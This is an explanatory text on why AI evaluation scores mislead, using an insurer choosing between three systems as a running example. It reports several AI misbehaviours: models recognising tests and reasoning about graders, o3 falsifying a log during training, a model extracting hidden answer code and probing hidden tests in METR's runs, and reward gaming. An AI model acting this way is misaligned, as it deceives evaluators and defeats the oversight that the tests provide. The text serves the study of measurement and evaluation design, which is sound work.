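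This applies the framework that Wallach and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ASSERT, proposed for separating a concept from its measurement. In the deception audit, the researchers defined deception as making a significant claim that conflicts with the available evidence or goes beyond it. They turned this definition into ten criteria. Six cover things a system must not do, such as inventing evidence, and four cover things it should do when the situation calls for them, such as admitting uncertainty. The researchers wrote five scenarios for each combination of the six forbidden behaviours and four kinds of conversation, which gives the 120 cases.

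The written specification also names the models that play the user and the judge. ASSERT saves the results of each stage, so researchers can, for example, change the judge and rerun only the grading. Any difference must then come from the judge. The researchers also suggest trusting a difference in scores between systems only if it is large compared with the changes that other reasonable choices would produce. By this rule, the insurer shouldn't treat B's lead of 1.7 points as decisive, since changing the judge alone moved one rate by 15 points.

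Writing the choices down helps more with some of the seven problems than with others.

| Problem | What ASSERT does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Task without a full specification | States which cases the result covers | Situations that no test case contains |
| Wording and chance | Shows their size through reruns and other simulated users | Wordings that nobody tried |
| Surrounding software | Can run the same cases on each version of the product | The choice of which version to score |
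| Updates | Repeats the same audit before and after | When to call the result a new system |
| Linked qualities | Little, since each audit covers one concept | Effects on everything outside the audit |
| Rare failures | Little, since the audit had 120 cases | A failure rate of up to 2.5% even after a perfect result |
| AI graders | Names the judge and makes it easy to replace | Which judge is right |

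Underspecification, linked qualities and rare failures remain almost entirely unaddressed. More cases of the same kind would narrow the range of error around the 82%, but that range covers only the population the researchers defined. It doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, and applying it to real customers requires a separate argument that the test cases resemble theirs.

The tool also depends on AI models at nearly every stage. One model helps draft the criteria, others write the scenarios and play the user, and another grades the result, so they may share the same blind spots. When the researchers tried different models for the first stage, some produced only a few narrow patterns of deception, while others produced a richer list with some odd entries. Researchers are supposed to edit these drafts, and Fogliato and colleagues accept that the editing also involves choices. If the insurer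 adopted the method, its claims handlers would need to read the criteria for a "correctly filed" letter before anyone ran the test.

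## When developers, systems and attackers respond to the measurement

The people and systems that a score ranks can also respond to it. If the insurer announces that it will buy the system with the best average, the suppliers learn which letters, checklist items and attacks count. The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell observed that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people aim for it, and Yu and colleagues apply their point to safety benchmarks. A supplier can raise its robustness score by making its system better at reading damaged letters, which is what the insurer wants, but the score misleads when it rises more than the quality does.

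### Training on the test

Test contamination means that a model's training data included questions or answers from the test. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 100 altered letters came from a public website, and B's supplier trained its model on text from the web. B files those 50 letters correctly because it has seen them, and 35 of the 50 new ones, so it scores 85. On entirely new letters it would score 70, and its equal-weight average would fall from 71.7 to 66.7, level with C and below A. This can happen without anyone at the supplier cheating or knowing that the letters were in the data.

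The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

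OpenAI had engineers audit the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the report didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. If nobody could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, an honest solver could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

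Some models already knew details of the tasks that they hadn't been given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task's report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning text mentioned the later software version that introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this from the task's identification number alone.

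The audit shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the set, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months, but GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well. GPT-5 also had the answers when it questioned the models and could have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given too much away. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports its own runs of the test, now also labels the test "Flawed".

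Contamination can change models' rankings as well as their scores, because each developer trains on different data. A buyer can't correct for this without knowing how much of the test each model has seen, and no company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed that information.

### Disclosing for the index

There is direct evidence that companies also adapt their disclosures to a transparency index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that all eight companies included in both of the first two editions improved their scores. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 75, and OpenAI from 48 to 49. Companies met 17% of the indicators on computing power in the first edition and 51% in the second. The paper attributes the rise to information that companies disclosed through the index, and Wan and colleagues add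 that some companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

The index is partly meant to prompt this response, so a higher score isn't in itself a sign of gaming. But companies seem to have disclosed most where disclosure was easy. Several earned points by stating that they used no human labour to create training data, which is easy to say if it is true. Almost all still said little about the copyright status of their data, or about the countries and industries in which people use their models. Some companies may not know those things, so the pattern doesn't prove that they chose the easy points.

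Companies can also respond by declining to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest American developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. None of this shows that a company published false information to gain points, though the index might not detect it if one had.

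### Systems that recognise a test

A trained system can itself respond to the measurement. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They report each model's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

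These results show what models can do when asked to look for a test, but models also mention tests unprompted. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported on an experimental run that was part of o3's training. OpenAI was rewarding the model for solving hard tasks and had not yet started its safety training. The researchers also gave it scenarios designed to reveal deception or disobedience. The share of these scenarios in which its reasoning text mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no scenarios of this type. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

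In March 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up on a wider habit the researchers call metagaming: reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that the scenario doesn't mention. Metagaming also increased on tests of ability. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases late in this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

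The written reasoning therefore gives only a minimum. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models, and reports that a simple classifier could use each model's activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Contamination can contribute to this, since a model can recognise a test by remembering it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of known benchmarks among the grounds that models cite in their reasoning.

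It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. Awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved, according to OpenAI. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as when they didn't say so. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test and to act on that knowledge vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured. In at least one case, this doubt led an outside evaluator to decline to give an assessment, because the model seemed to recognise the test.

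The error can go either way, so testers can't correct it by subtracting a few points. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The insurer's robustness score is probably the least affected, since a system has little to gain by filing test letters more carefully than real ones. The security score is more doubtful. If C resists stock attack letters partly because they look like a test, it may do worse against a letter that looks like an ordinary claim.

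### Systems that exploit the scoring

A system can also get a high score without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

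METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and the results were very different.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

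The insurer could face the same choice on a small scale. Suppose the testers accidentally left the list of correct categories where the systems could read it, and B looked up 10 of its 85 correct answers.

| Treatment of the 10 letters | B's robustness | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 75.0 | 68.3 | A (70.0) |
| Discard | 83.3 | 71.1 | B |
| Count as successes | 85.0 | 71.7 | B |

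The analysts should choose the treatment before they see which system it favours, and they should publish the number of suspicious cases, since a score of 85 with ten looked-up answers means something different to the board from an 85 with none. They will miss some cases, and a system that hides its shortcuts better will look more honest. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, but wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

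Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that when developers train a model on a reward signal it can game, they may reinforce the gaming and other unwanted behaviour. A supplier that trained its system on the insurer's scoring rule would run this risk.

### Attackers who change their methods

The security score differs from the other two because attackers try to make it wrong. A percentage of attacks resisted holds only for the attacks the testers tried, with the skills and time they had. Published defences for AI systems have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Most safety benchmarks don't test for this. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 33 searched for new variants of known problems, and only 72 stated which risks they left out.

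Suppose the insurer hires specialists who study each product before attacking it. The security score falls from 60 to 40 for A, from 80 to 30 for B and from 95 to 60 for C. The other columns and the equal weights stay the same.

| System | Security, first test | Security, stronger test | Average, first test | Average, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
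| C | 95 | 60 | 66.7 | 55.0 |

A now wins by more than eight points, although the weights and products have not changed. B loses the most, falling from second most secure to least secure, because its defences worked mainly against the attacks in the first test.

The new winner, A, isn't an obviously safe choice either, since 60% of attacks against it succeed. It wins because it lost the fewest points and its transparency score still counts for a third of the total. With the board's swing weights on full scales, which put more weight on security, C would come first with 60.6, ahead of A with 59.0 and B with 55.4. A security floor of 75 would reject all three.

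Both security columns are correct for the attackers they describe. An insurer that expects only attackers who copy tricks from web forums could reasonably use the first, but medical records are valuable enough to attract specialists. Mixing the columns would be the worst option, because readers could then compare C's 60 from the stronger test with B's 80 from the weaker one.

### What the remedies cost

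Secret tests protect against contamination and against suppliers who tune their products to the questions. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, an approach it describes as resource-intensive. For public tests, it recommends passwords and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find test files and remove them from training data. Canary strings work only if developers do this filtering. Tests are also hard to keep secret, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can read every letter the insurer sends.

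Outsiders also can't check a secret test. OpenAI's auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and running its tests, and a buyer who sees only a score could not have found them. The insurer can limit this problem by showing the letters to an auditor, or by publishing them after it has signed the contract, when it no longer needs them.

Refreshed tests give suppliers less time to learn the answers, but scores on each new version can't be compared directly with old ones. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July the company had withdrawn its recommendation, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Its automated review flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and its engineers flagged 249. Some tests rejected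 correct repairs and others accepted incomplete ones, so nobody can correct the old scores simply by adding or subtracting points. Contamination was much rarer than in the earlier set, which suggests that a new test can avoid one fault and still have others.

Testers can keep old and new scores partly comparable by running both tests once on the same systems. Suppose A scores 70 and C scores 75 on both the old letters and the new ones, while B falls from 85 to 70. The new letters are probably no harder, so B's fall suggests contamination. If all three had fallen by about ten points, the testers could add ten to new scores when comparing them with old ones. That adjustment assumes that a future system would lose the same ten points, which becomes less plausible with every new version.

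Independent testers have less reason than suppliers to choose flattering conditions, but they depend on the supplier for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning text, which a customer wouldn't normally get. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

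Independent testing also costs money. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad benchmark, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the testers use their models for free. They call for more investment in institutions that set standards and share testing tools, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of what a central agency can organise. Outside testing doesn't guarantee that scores stay comparable over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so its earlier results on SWE-bench Verified may not be comparable with its later ones. It also runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

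Stating the attacker budget would have prevented most of the confusion about the insurer's security column. The budget covers the attackers' skill, time, number of attempts and computing use, and testers can report it without publishing any attacks. They might report that C resists 95 of 100 attempts by amateurs with an hour each, and 60 of 100 by specialists with a month. The buyer can then use the figure for the attackers it expects.

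Attackers can do more with the same budget each year as their tools improve. If next year's specialists get C down to 50 in the same month of work, its score will fall although the product hasn't changed. The insurer can also keep a frozen set of attacks and repeat it after every update. A drop on the frozen set means the product has become worse, but a rise may mean only that the supplier has trained against those attacks. The frozen set is useful for checking updates, but the composite should use the result from current attackers, with the year and the budget printed beside it.

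Evaluation awareness has no comparable remedy yet. Researchers have adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users, but this requires access that buyers of commercial products don't have. A simpler option for the insurer is to mix its test letters into the ordinary post during a trial period, in the same format and at the same times of day, so that the system has fewer clues that it is being tested. Clerks would have to make sure that no test claim led to a payment. The results would be comparable across A, B and C if all three ran in the same weeks, but not with a supplier's own laboratory score.
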